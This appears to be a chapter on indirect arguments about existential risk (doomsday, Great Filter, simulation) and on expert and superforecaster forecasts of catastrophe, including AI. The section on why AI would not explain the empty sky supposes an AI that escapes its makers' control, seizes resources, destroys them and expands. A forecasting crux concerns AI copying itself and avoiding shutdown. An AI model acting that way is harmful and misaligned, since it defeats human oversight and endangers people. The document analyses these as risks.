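Some indirect arguments don't rely on the record of past disasters. The doomsday argument starts from the number of people born before us, the Great Filter argument from the lack of visible aliens, and the simulation argument from what future computers might run. Taken at face value, these arguments could change an estimate of existential risk more than all the evidence about wars, diseases and asteroids. Whether they should be taken at face value depends largely on how to reason about being one observer among many, which is also the source of disagreement about the anthropic shadow.

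### The doomsday argument

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter discovered the doomsday argument in the early 1980s but did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie developed it at length, and Richard Gott independently found a related version. *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* explains it with a hundred cubicles numbered from 1 to 100. A fair coin toss determines whether every cubicle holds a person or only the first ten do. You are in one of the occupied cubicles, open the door and see the number 7. As when Jacob learns his name in Thomas's example, the evidence favours the smaller population by ten to one, so you should be about 91 per cent confident that there are only ten people.

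The argument then replaces the cubicles with birth ranks, the positions of people in the order of their births. The primer puts yours at about 60 billion. On one hypothesis, humanity dies out soon and 200 billion people ever live. On the other, it survives, settles the galaxy and reaches a total of 200 trillion. Suppose that the ordinary evidence about hazards gives the smaller total a probability of 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. Your birth rank is 1,000 times more probable if there are 200 billion places in the sequence than if there are 200 trillion, so

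new odds = 1/19 × 1,000 ≈ 53

or a probability of about 98 per cent.

The step from cubicles to birth ranks relies on the self-sampling assumption. Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, define this as the rule that you should reason as if you were a random sample from your reference class, which is all the observers you count as comparable to yourself. The rule only specifies how confident you should be about your own place in history if you know what the world contains. Bostrom and Ćirković do not suppose that people were actually assigned their places at random.

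### What the 98 per cent leaves out

Even under the self-sampling assumption, the result does not mean a 98 per cent chance of extinction this century. *Apocalypse Now?* (Simpson, 2016) puts births at about 140 million a year. At that rate, a species that has had 60 billion members would need another thousand years to reach 200 billion.

The calculation also allows only two possible totals. Schwarz, in *Reasoning about doom*, objects that there are many others, and that each small total has far more large ones competing with it. A worked example shows how much this matters. Take Simpson's figure of 100 billion births so far, so that extinction in 2100 would mean a total of about 110 billion. A reader gives that a probability of 5 per cent. If humanity gets through the century, she thinks there is a one in five chance that the total will only double, to 220 billion, and a four in five chance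 that it will reach 220 trillion. Compared with extinction in 2100, her birth rank is half as probable on the middle total and 1/2,000 as probable on the largest. Its average probability if humanity survives the century is therefore

(0.2 × 1/2) + (0.8 × 1/2,000) ≈ 0.1

of what it is if humanity does not. The likelihood ratio is about 10, and her estimate rises from 5 to 34 per cent. If she had been sure that survival meant 220 trillion people, it would have risen to 99 per cent. Most of the force of the original version comes from leaving out middling futures.

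Gott's version doesn't require choosing particular totals. A randomly chosen human has a 95 per cent chance of being in the middle 95 per cent of all humans who will ever be born, in order of birth. If we are in that group, the number of people still to come is between 1/39 of the number so far and 39 times that number. With 100 billion births so far and 140 million a year from now on, humanity has between 18 and 28,000 years left, a range wide enough to be compatible with almost any view about the present century.

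Simpson gets a more definite forecast by averaging over many ways in which observers might be divided among civilisations. If r people have lived so far, the chance that humanity ends within the next B births is

B/(B + r)

About 10 billion more births are expected by 2100, so if r is 100 billion, the chance of extinction by then is roughly 9 per cent. Simpson, who wrote ten years earlier and allowed r to be three times higher or lower, estimated 13 per cent for the rest of the century, or about 0.2 per cent a year.

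His formula is the one that Sevilla and Erdil recommend for a record without any disasters, with births in place of years. Counting in years over the whole history of *Homo sapiens* would give about 0.04 per cent. The answer in births is so much higher because the population has grown, and the next 74 years will contain a tenth as many births as all of the past. The calculation ignores weapons, germs and computers, so it is at most a starting point for someone who knows nothing else. Schwarz gives the example of a colony of bacteria that has doubled every hour for days. Anyone who knew that would expect the colony to keep growing for a while, whatever the birth rank of a given bacterium. We also know a great deal about humanity besides our birth ranks, though Schwarz admits that it is hard to say how to weigh it all.

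### The assumption that cancels the shift

The most popular reply is the self-indication assumption, which says that your own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. The philosopher Dennis Dieks first used it against the doomsday argument in 1992. In the example with 200 billion and 200 trillion people, it works like this:

| Step | Odds of the smaller total |
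|---|---|
| Evidence about hazards | 1 to 19 |
| You exist, which is 1,000 times likelier with the larger total | 1 to 19,000 |
| Your birth rank is about 60 billion, which favours the smaller total by 1,000 | 1 to 19 |

The probability returns to its original 5 per cent. The two updates cancel exactly for any pair of totals above your birth rank, because your existence multiplies the odds on a total N by N and your birth rank multiplies them by 1/N.

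Bostrom and Ćirković think the self-indication assumption, which says that our existence favours theories with more observers, is harder to accept than the doomsday argument it is meant to defeat. In their best-known example, physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. A philosopher tells them not to bother with the deciding experiment, because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely to be true. The physicists then run an experiment that has only a one in a million chance of misleading them, and the result favours the theory with fewer observers. The philosopher still considers the other theory a million times more likely and bets on it.

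Ken Olum, who defends the self-indication assumption in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, accepts that the philosopher is right if the two theories start out equally probable, but suggests they may not. If a stranger offers to turn your dollar into ten tomorrow, you might give him a small chance of keeping his word. If he offers ten million, you still keep your dollar, so you must think he is much less likely to pay. Theories that describe enormous universes might deserve a lower starting probability for the same reason. Bostrom and Ćirković reply that cosmologists show no such reluctance about large universes, and that two theories could describe universes of equal size with very different numbers of observers.

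*The Noonday Argument* (2021) points out that the doomsday argument has the same defect in reverse, since it makes people extremely confident that distant populations they have never observed are small. Taken far enough, this kind of reasoning can even favour the hypothesis that you are the only observer.

The case against the doomsday argument is easiest to see when the chance of disaster is known. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* describes a bomb that will destroy the world only if a random number generator picks 47 from the numbers 1 to 50, a 1 in 50 chance. If it picks any other number, humanity will probably have a very long future. But if that future contains 1,000 times as many people, someone who reasons from birth rank has to multiply the odds of disaster, 1 to 49, by 1,000, and should be 95 per cent confident that the generator will pick 47. The paper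 also discusses Bostrom's case of Adam and Eve, who firmly intend to have a child, which would lead to a population of billions, unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. On the doomsday reasoning, Adam can expect the deer to appear without hunting for it.

Bostrom has accepted this result about Adam, arguing that any way of using probabilities will mislead some people in unusual circumstances. Brewer and colleagues, who keep a penalty of 1/N on large totals, defend the reasoning similarly. They imagine someone born in Monaco who knows nothing else about the sizes of countries. If she began with no preference between countries, she should put the chance that Monaco has more people than the United States at 3/4. She would be wrong, but she would have reasoned correctly from unrepresentative evidence. They call the penalty modest and say that strong background knowledge will usually outweigh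 it.

The Monaco case is persuasive because its inhabitant knows so little, whereas Adam knows how often deer limp past and the person next to the bomb knows how the generator works. A penalty of 1/N is also modest only when the rival totals are close, and in these cases they differ by factors of thousands or billions. Thomas's principle, that people who know who they are should match their beliefs to the known chances, gives the sensible answer of 1 in 50.

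Simpson maintains that the self-indication assumption doesn't cancel the doomsday argument. A universe can have many observers because it has a few huge civilisations or many small ones, and the second kind of universe contains more people with birth ranks like ours. Favouring universes with more observers therefore gives us no reason to expect our own civilisation to be large. This reasoning works if the total number of observers is independent of how long civilisations last. But if planets and biology determine how many civilisations arise, longer-lived civilisations add observers, and the assumption does cancel the doomsday argument. This second possibility seems more natural, because it is hard to see why fewer civilisations should arise if each one lasts longer.

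### Who belongs in the reference class

Bostrom rejects both the doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption because he thinks the self-sampling assumption ignores part of what people know about their own position, including which moment of their lives they are at. If you include that knowledge, the reference class may depend on your information at the time, and you need not treat yourself as a random draw from a class that includes everyone born in the far future. He and Ćirković conclude that the doomsday argument is inconclusive because it depends on starting beliefs about one's place in the world that a reasonable person may reject.

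*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* replies that excluding future people from the reference class ignores ordinary evidence. If a small total guarantees that you are among the first 200 billion humans and a large one doesn't, finding yourself among them favours the small total, whichever reference class you choose. If the question is how many humans there will ever be, a class that excludes future people also breaks Brewer and colleagues' rule about how large the class must be. Among classes that are large enough, they think the choice is mostly harmless. You can compare yourself with all *Homo sapiens* or with the whole genus *Homo*, and each comparison gives an estimate for that group.

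Simpson illustrates a harmless choice of whom to count by ranking people from south to north. He was born at about 56 degrees north, and the number of Scots born south of him is a fair guide to the number born north of him. The same is true if he counts Europeans instead. But it would be a mistake to start counting at the nearest landmark to his south and conclude that hardly anyone lives to his north. He thinks people make the same mistake when they count only those born since the invention of nuclear weapons and conclude that the end is near.

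A small total number of humans ever born would not have to mean disaster. *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* mentions that people might become so different that they no longer belong to our class, or that the birth rate might fall so low that the remaining births are spread over a very long time. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, raises the more basic objection that reason never compels anyone to adopt a particular set of beliefs purely about which observer they are.

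The doomsday argument therefore has little effect on the estimate for this century. It has no effect on a reader who accepts the self-indication assumption, and it should have none on one who thinks that Adam has no reason to expect the deer. But if a reader accepts self-sampling with a broad reference class, her estimate might rise several times over, as in the example that went from 5 to 34 per cent. In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen (2019) develops a related argument that starts from how important we seem to be in history rather than from how early we were born. It avoids what he considers the crucial flaw of the original. But he says that we can also respond to it without raising our estimate of extinction risk, by becoming much less confident that we can affect the distant future.

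### The Great Filter

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" Our galaxy has at least a hundred billion stars, and a civilisation able to travel between them could settle them all in perhaps ten million years, a small fraction of the galaxy's age. Yet astronomers see no sign that any civilisation has done so. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, concluded that any given piece of dead matter must have an astronomically low chance of ever producing life that expands and lasts. He called the obstacles to producing such life the Great Filter, and asked how much of it humanity has already passed.

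Besides the origin of life, possible filters in our past include the appearance of cells with nuclei and of sexual reproduction. A filter ahead of us would have to be extraordinarily reliable, because if a million civilisations arose in the galaxy and 99 per cent destroyed themselves, ten thousand would still be left to spread through it.

Hanson concluded that evidence of aliens would probably be bad news, because the easier it was for life to get as far as us, the worse our prospects are. This table assumes, for simplicity, that there is a single very hard step. The second column gives invented starting probabilities, and the other columns show how they would change if explorers found life elsewhere that had arisen independently of life on Earth.

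| Where the hard step is | Before any discovery | After finding microbes | After finding multicellular life |
|---|---|---|---|
| The origin of life | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| From microbes to multicellular life | 25% | 62% | 0% |
| From multicellular life to technology | 5% | 13% | 33% |
| Ahead of us | 10% | 25% | 67% |

Each discovery shows that some step was not so hard, so the other possibilities become more likely. Bostrom therefore thought that a relatively advanced organism would be an especially depressing find. The conclusion depends on the life having arisen independently of life on Earth. If a meteorite had carried microbes from Earth to Mars, we would learn nothing from them about how hard it is for life to begin.

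Life's early start on Earth, perhaps within half a billion years, is much weaker evidence. Only planets where life began early enough for observers to evolve have anyone to notice when it began. Brewer and colleagues conclude that life could still be very rare despite its early start here.

### How surprising an empty galaxy is

People usually estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by the share of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each, the shares of those that develop life, intelligence and detectable technology, and the number of years a civilisation remains detectable. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor.

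They show this with a simplified example. Suppose that the chance of a civilisation around each star is the product of nine factors, and that each factor is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of finding none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if one draws each factor at random from its range, and repeats this many times, about 21 per cent of the simulated galaxies are empty, because a few unusually low draws are enough to make the product tiny. Both calculations use the same best guesses, but the paradox arises only in the one that treats them as certain.

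Their actual estimate uses ranges based on current science. The widest by far is for the origin of life, which they think is uncertain by at least 200 orders of magnitude because nobody knows how the first self-copying molecules formed. Before taking the silence into account, the average number of civilisations per galaxy like ours is 27 million, but there is a 52 per cent chance that the expected number is below one, so we are probably alone in the galaxy, and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Taking the silence into account raises the probability that we are alone in the galaxy to between 53 and 99.6 per cent. The low end assumes only that radio searches of nearby stars have found nothing, and the high end assumes that settlers would have reached us by now if they existed.

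The 52 per cent figure allows a rough estimate of what the absence of visible aliens implies about the future. Suppose a reader gives a 5 per cent chance to the hypothesis that practically every technological civilisation destroys itself before anyone can see it. An empty galaxy is all but certain if the hypothesis is true, and has a probability of about 52 per cent otherwise. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.52, or about 1.9, which raises the reader's estimate from 5 to 9 per cent. A reader who relied on the single best guesses would have used a ratio with more than forty zeros and become almost certain that the hypothesis was true.

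Sandberg and colleagues reach the same conclusion by looking at each factor separately. Our failure to detect aliens lowers their median estimate for the share of planets with life by a factor of at least 7, and on some versions of the evidence by 10³⁷. It lowers their median estimate for how long civilisations last by a factor of two at most. Nearly all the change is therefore in the share of planets with life, the factor we know least about. They call the lack of detections "only very weak evidence" about whether we will soon go extinct.

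Their conclusion would change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the steps behind us to less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding independent life nearby could remove much of that uncertainty by ruling out the possibility that life hardly ever begins. For now, the argument supports at most a small increase in the estimated risk of existential catastrophe.

The self-indication assumption makes the filter more worrying. It favours universes with many observers, which are more likely to be ones where life commonly gets as far as us. If it does and we still see no aliens, the hard step is more likely to be ahead of us. A reader who uses the assumption to escape the doomsday argument therefore can't simply drop it when considering the filter. Brewer and colleagues avoid this consequence because, on their approach, the existence of any particular observer shows little more than that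 somebody was likely to exist somewhere. However, their approach still lowers the probability of large human populations, as the doomsday argument does.

### Civilisations that expand

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) offer a different explanation of the silence. They distinguish quiet civilisations, which are hard to see, from loud ones, which spread fast, last a long time and visibly change the regions they occupy.

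Their model starts from the puzzle that humans seem to have appeared very early. If life must complete n hard steps, each of which usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, the chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, their middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 2⁶ = 64 times as likely to produce an advanced civilisation. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly two thousand times as long, so we would expect most civilisations to arise around longer-lived stars, far in the future.

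Hanson and colleagues suggest that loud civilisations limit how late a civilisation like ours can appear. Once they have filled the universe, no new civilisation can arise in an empty region, so any that does must arise early. The model has three parameters: the number of hard steps, the rate at which loud civilisations appear, and the speed at which they spread. Fitted to the evidence, it implies that loud civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the volume of the universe, and that our descendants could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

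On this account, we don't see expanding civilisations because they spread at more than half the speed of light. A civilisation that spreads nearly as fast as its own light arrives soon after it becomes visible. It therefore already occupies most of the places from which it could be seen, and nobody like us can arise there. A new civilisation should expect to see an empty sky even if others are spreading through the universe, so an empty sky is not evidence that expansion always fails.

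A possible weakness of the model is its motivating puzzle, that we seem to have appeared early. Planets around small, long-lived stars may be poor places for life, because of flares or because one side always faces the star, in which case we would not be so early. Hanson and colleagues answer that this objection works only if almost all such planets are unsuitable for life, not if they are merely less suitable.

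For humanity's prospects, the important quantity is R, the number of quiet civilisations for each one that becomes loud. If R is 1,000, a civilisation like ours has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming loud. Hanson and colleagues calculate how large R has to be before we should expect even one other quiet civilisation in various places:

| Where the other civilisation is | R must be more than |
|---|---|
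| Active anywhere we could in principle see | 1,000 |
| In our galaxy at any time in the past | 10,000 |
| Active in our galaxy now | 10,000,000 |

The first and last rows assume that a quiet civilisation lasts a million years. Detecting an alien radio signal from within the galaxy would thus suggest that civilisations like ours almost never expand. Hanson and colleagues also note that the self-indication assumption favours larger values of R, in proportion to their size.

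Even a very high R need not mean a high risk this century. A civilisation could fail to become loud because it goes extinct, can't travel between stars or doesn't want to. The model also allows about ten million years for a civilisation to become loud. Suppose that R is 1,000, that every failure is an extinction, and that the risk is constant throughout that period. The probability of surviving is then 1 in 1,000, which requires an annual risk of only 7 in 10 million, or about 1 in 14,000 a century. The risk in our own century would be high only if the danger were concentrated soon after the invention of powerful technology. It may be, but we can't learn that from the absence of aliens, only from analysing the technologies.

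### Why AI would not explain the silence

Only some of the hazards ahead could serve as a Great Filter. A civilisation that died in a plague or a nuclear war would leave its galaxy quiet, but one that lost control to the kind of AI that worries Carlsmith might not. Such a system would seek resources for its own objectives, and there are more resources in other solar systems. After destroying its makers, it would have as much reason to spread as they had, and we would see its work as easily as theirs.

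An empty sky is therefore about equally probable whether civilisations usually keep control of their machines and expand, or lose control to machines that expand, so it is little evidence for either. AI takeovers could explain the silence only if the AI nearly always stopped expanding soon after it took control, or broke down.

An AI that destroyed its makers might also spread inconspicuously. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the evidence counts against loud civilisations that use the energy of whole galaxies, but does not rule out machines that expand quietly. In that case, however, the empty sky would be explained by the machines' quietness, and machines that still served their makers could be just as quiet. The filter argument therefore has little bearing on the risk from AI, which accounts for more than half of Ord's total.

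### The simulation argument

Bostrom's simulation argument also concerns what becomes of civilisations like ours. It concludes that at least one of three statements is true:

1. We are almost certain never to reach the posthuman stage.
2. Almost all posthuman civilisations lack individuals who run large numbers of ancestor-simulations, meaning detailed computer simulations of the human-like people they descend from.
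3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

The reasoning is a matter of counting. Let f be the share of civilisations at our stage that become posthuman, s the share of those that run ancestor-simulations, and n the average number of populations the size of ours that each of them simulates. For every population that evolved naturally there are f × s × n simulated ones, so the share of people like us who are simulated is

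fsn/(fsn + 1)

Suppose that one civilisation in ten becomes posthuman, one in a hundred of those runs simulations, and each of these runs a million. Then fsn is 1,000, and 99.9 per cent of people with experiences like ours are in simulations. If n stays at a million, the share falls below half only when f × s is less than one in a million. That can happen because f is tiny (the first statement) or because s is tiny (the second). The formula constrains only their product, so we can't tell from it which of them is small.

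This is why the argument spreads probability among the three statements without establishing that we will die out. Suppose a reader starts with a 20 per cent chance that civilisations almost never become posthuman, a 30 per cent chance that they do but hardly ever simulate their ancestors, and a 50 per cent chance that simulations are common. If she accepts the argument, she should conclude that if simulations are common, she is almost certainly in one. Her probability for the first statement is still 20 per cent. But if she is sure she is not in a simulation, she has to discard the third possibility and divide its probability between the other two in the ratio 20 to 30. They become 40 and 60 per cent, so her probability that civilisations almost never become posthuman has doubled.

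Even the 40 per cent is not an estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100. The first statement has no deadline, and it would be true even if humanity survived for a million years without the necessary technology. The self-indication assumption lowers the statement's probability further, because there are far more people like us if simulations are common.

The weakest premise is that your confidence in being simulated should match the share of people who are simulated. It requires you to divide your confidence equally among everyone whose experiences are like yours. Adlam argues that rationality does not require this principle of indifference, partly because there can be several ways of dividing the possibilities equally, and they give different answers. A defender can cite the cubicle example in *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument*. If ninety people are in blue cubicles and ten in red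 ones, and everyone bets on blue, ninety of them win, so people who can't see the colour have good reason to bet on blue. It is less clear that this reasoning carries over to simulations, where nobody knows how many people are simulated or whether a simulated person would be conscious at all.

Bostrom concludes that the simulation argument makes it more likely that we are simulated, and less likely that the future contains many free individuals with great resources and human-like motives, since some of them would probably run simulations. The argument also adds a hazard, because whoever runs a simulation can switch it off. In 2002 Bostrom placed this third among the ways intelligent life might suddenly end, just above badly programmed superintelligence. Its contribution to the total risk would be the probability that we are simulated multiplied by the probability that such a simulation ends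 before 2100. Nobody has any evidence about the second probability, so there is no good reason to raise an estimate for this century by any particular amount because of this hazard.

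## Forecasts by experts, trained forecasters and markets

Someone who can't judge the hazards alone can consult experts, who know the subject, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurately estimating the probability of uncertain events. Before 2022, nobody had asked large numbers of both about the same risks using the same definitions. Ord's table gave one philosopher's opinion, and many other figures came from think-tank reports or quick polls at conferences.

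### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts had published or worked on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and biological risk. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, interview one of the organisers, who describes four stages:

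1. Participants made their first forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise.
3. The organisers merged these teams, so that the two groups had to argue with each other.
4. Each team read the forecasts of other teams and revised for the last time.

The organisers could not pay people for correctly predicting extinction, so they set money aside to reward accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2024. They also gave cash prizes to participants whose explanations their teammates voted most useful, and rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast.

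These are the median forecasts for 2100, where a catastrophe again means the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.07% |
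| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | About the same |

For AI and nuclear war, the experts are the specialists in that hazard.

The last row shows that the two groups agreed on asteroids, eruptions and other natural hazards, which have a long record. Their figure is also below 0.01 per cent a century, the tightest bound that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from human survival. This suggests that the experts do not exaggerate every risk and are not simply bad at handling small probabilities. The groups disagreed about technologies that have little or no record.

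Even so, some of the smaller numbers look unreliable. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, while Ord thought engineered pandemics were 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. Their estimates of the relative risk therefore differ by a factor of more than 200. Ord's figures cover permanent collapse as well as extinction, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

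The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, also found that participants who gave high estimates for AI risk tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. The arguments about nuclear winter have little to do with the arguments about AI, so part of each forecast probably reflects a general view of how fragile the world is. If so, a participant's estimates for the three hazards are not independent.

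### Why nobody was persuaded

Four months of argument had little effect. The experts' median for extinction by AI fell from 6 to 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 per cent. The gap in percentage points halved, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Ezra Karger, the organiser, says that news about AI safety at the time may have caused some of the change.

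Some of the debates were poor. An expert would cite Ord's book, and a superforecaster would reply that it was just one philosopher's opinion. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, complains in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that he met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and that the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers a less flattering explanation, which is that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed. Careful Bayesians who shared their evidence for four months should have moved closer together. People would also feel freer to seek confirmation when forecasting the distant future, because no result will arrive to prove them wrong. In support, the paper reports that the participants most worried about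 AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and that they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The first finding is weak evidence, because someone who sincerely expects the danger to come later would also make ordinary forecasts for the next two years.

The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This does not show that better judges were less worried, because people tend to assume that others share their views. Anyone with an unusual opinion would therefore score badly on this test, whether or not the opinion was right.

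The participants were not a random sample of experts or superforecasters either. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated existential risk as a priority, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half the experts and about a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters had declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong, which would leave a more worried group. The most worried experts may also have stayed away, because they would rather work on the risks than forecast them. Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two medians, since both groups could be wrong in the same direction.

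### Looking for the cause of the disagreement

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them to find out why. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts concerned about AI, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism movement and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Participants forecast the probability of existential catastrophe, which the project defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

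The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

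The participants then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1 per cent chance, but said that if it happened, their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The concerned group would become less worried if there was no such finding by 2030. The organisers calculated that, on average, learning the answer would shrink the gap between the two groups, 22.7 percentage points, by only 1.2 points.

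The sceptics and the concerned group both gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work by 2100. Their forecasts were also close when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a halving of the population and widespread misery. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance and the concerned group 40 per cent. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

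So the groups disagreed largely about timing, though not entirely, because the thousand-year question also counted disasters that humanity could survive. Someone can think AI will eventually be very dangerous and still give a tiny probability of catastrophe by 2100.

The rest of the disagreement was about which comparison people found natural. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species, *Homo sapiens*, arrived. This is the reference class problem again, and neither side could give the other a decisive reason to change its comparison. The sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, so a chain of premises like Carlsmith's was unlikely to change their views much.

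### The first results

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Three of the questions concerned standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and a fourth asked when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached that level in July 2025.

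| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each of these four outcomes 2.2 to 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The outcomes are far from independent, since all four came from the same general improvement in language models. The results may therefore favour the experts' view of AI progress by closer to 3 or 4 to 1 than the about 65 to 1 we would get by multiplying the ratios as if the outcomes were independent.

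Superforecasters did better than the experts on climate technology. In 2024, machines captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes and the experts' was 600,000. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was, and the experts were further off. The experts had expected faster technological change than the superforecasters in both fields, but were more accurate in only one.

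Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

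The Forecasting Research Institute then checked whether participants who were more accurate on short-run questions gave higher or lower estimates of the various long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero.

The best forecasters did not cluster at one end of the range of estimates, so a reader cannot simply adopt their view. Even if they had, relying on them would mean assuming that skill at predicting the next two years carries over to the next eighty, and nobody has tested this. Forecasting tournaments have mostly shown skill on questions where the true chance is between about 20 and 80 per cent. There is little evidence about whether anyone can tell a risk of 1 per cent from a risk of 1 in 10,000, and the wording of a question can change the answers enormously.

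Waiting won't help much either. The specialists' 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100 implies a 97 per cent chance of survival, and the superforecasters' estimate implies 99.62 per cent. If humanity is still here in 2100, the likelihood ratio will be only 1.03 in the superforecasters' favour, which is very weak evidence that their forecast was better.

The surprises about AI should still have some effect on the superforecasters' estimate. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked them to suppose that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would exist by 2070. AGI usually means AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can. On that assumption, Astral Codex Ten reports, their median probability of extinction by AI rose from 0.38 to 1 per cent. Someone who trusted the superforecasters about everything except the pace of AI might therefore adopt a figure of about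 1 per cent, still only a third of the specialists' estimate.

The next large batch of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent.

### The expert panel in 2026

Forecasts from the summer of 2022 predate ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a more recent source, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to *Introducing LEAP*, the project will repeatedly survey the same kinds of people for three years, including computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy institute staff, superforecasters and members of the public.

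The ninth round ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results. The panel considered two scenarios for 2030. If progress is slow, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 per cent of humanity:

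| By the end of | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert put the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent if progress is rapid. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in that scenario, and 30 per cent if progress is slow.

These forecasts include disasters far short of extinction, such as one that killed a billion people and left about 7 billion alive. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median forecast for extinction by AI was about a quarter of their forecast for catastrophe by AI, and the superforecasters' was about a fifth. If the same proportions held for the new panel, a 10 per cent forecast for catastrophe would correspond to 2 or 2.5 per cent for extinction. The probability of existential catastrophe could be higher than that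 of extinction, since AI might take permanent control without killing many people.

The figures are also conditional on how fast AI improves, so combining them into a single number requires estimating how likely each scenario is. A reader who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would get 6 per cent.

An earlier LEAP survey included a question relevant to this choice. In August and September 2025, it asked 277 experts for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem (*Wave 2*, 2025). These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians had solved only one in twenty-five years. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that OpenAI published a solution to another on 8 September 2026. About 10,000 AI agents had taken 88 hours to solve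 this one, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow. An AI-assisted proof of a third, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November.

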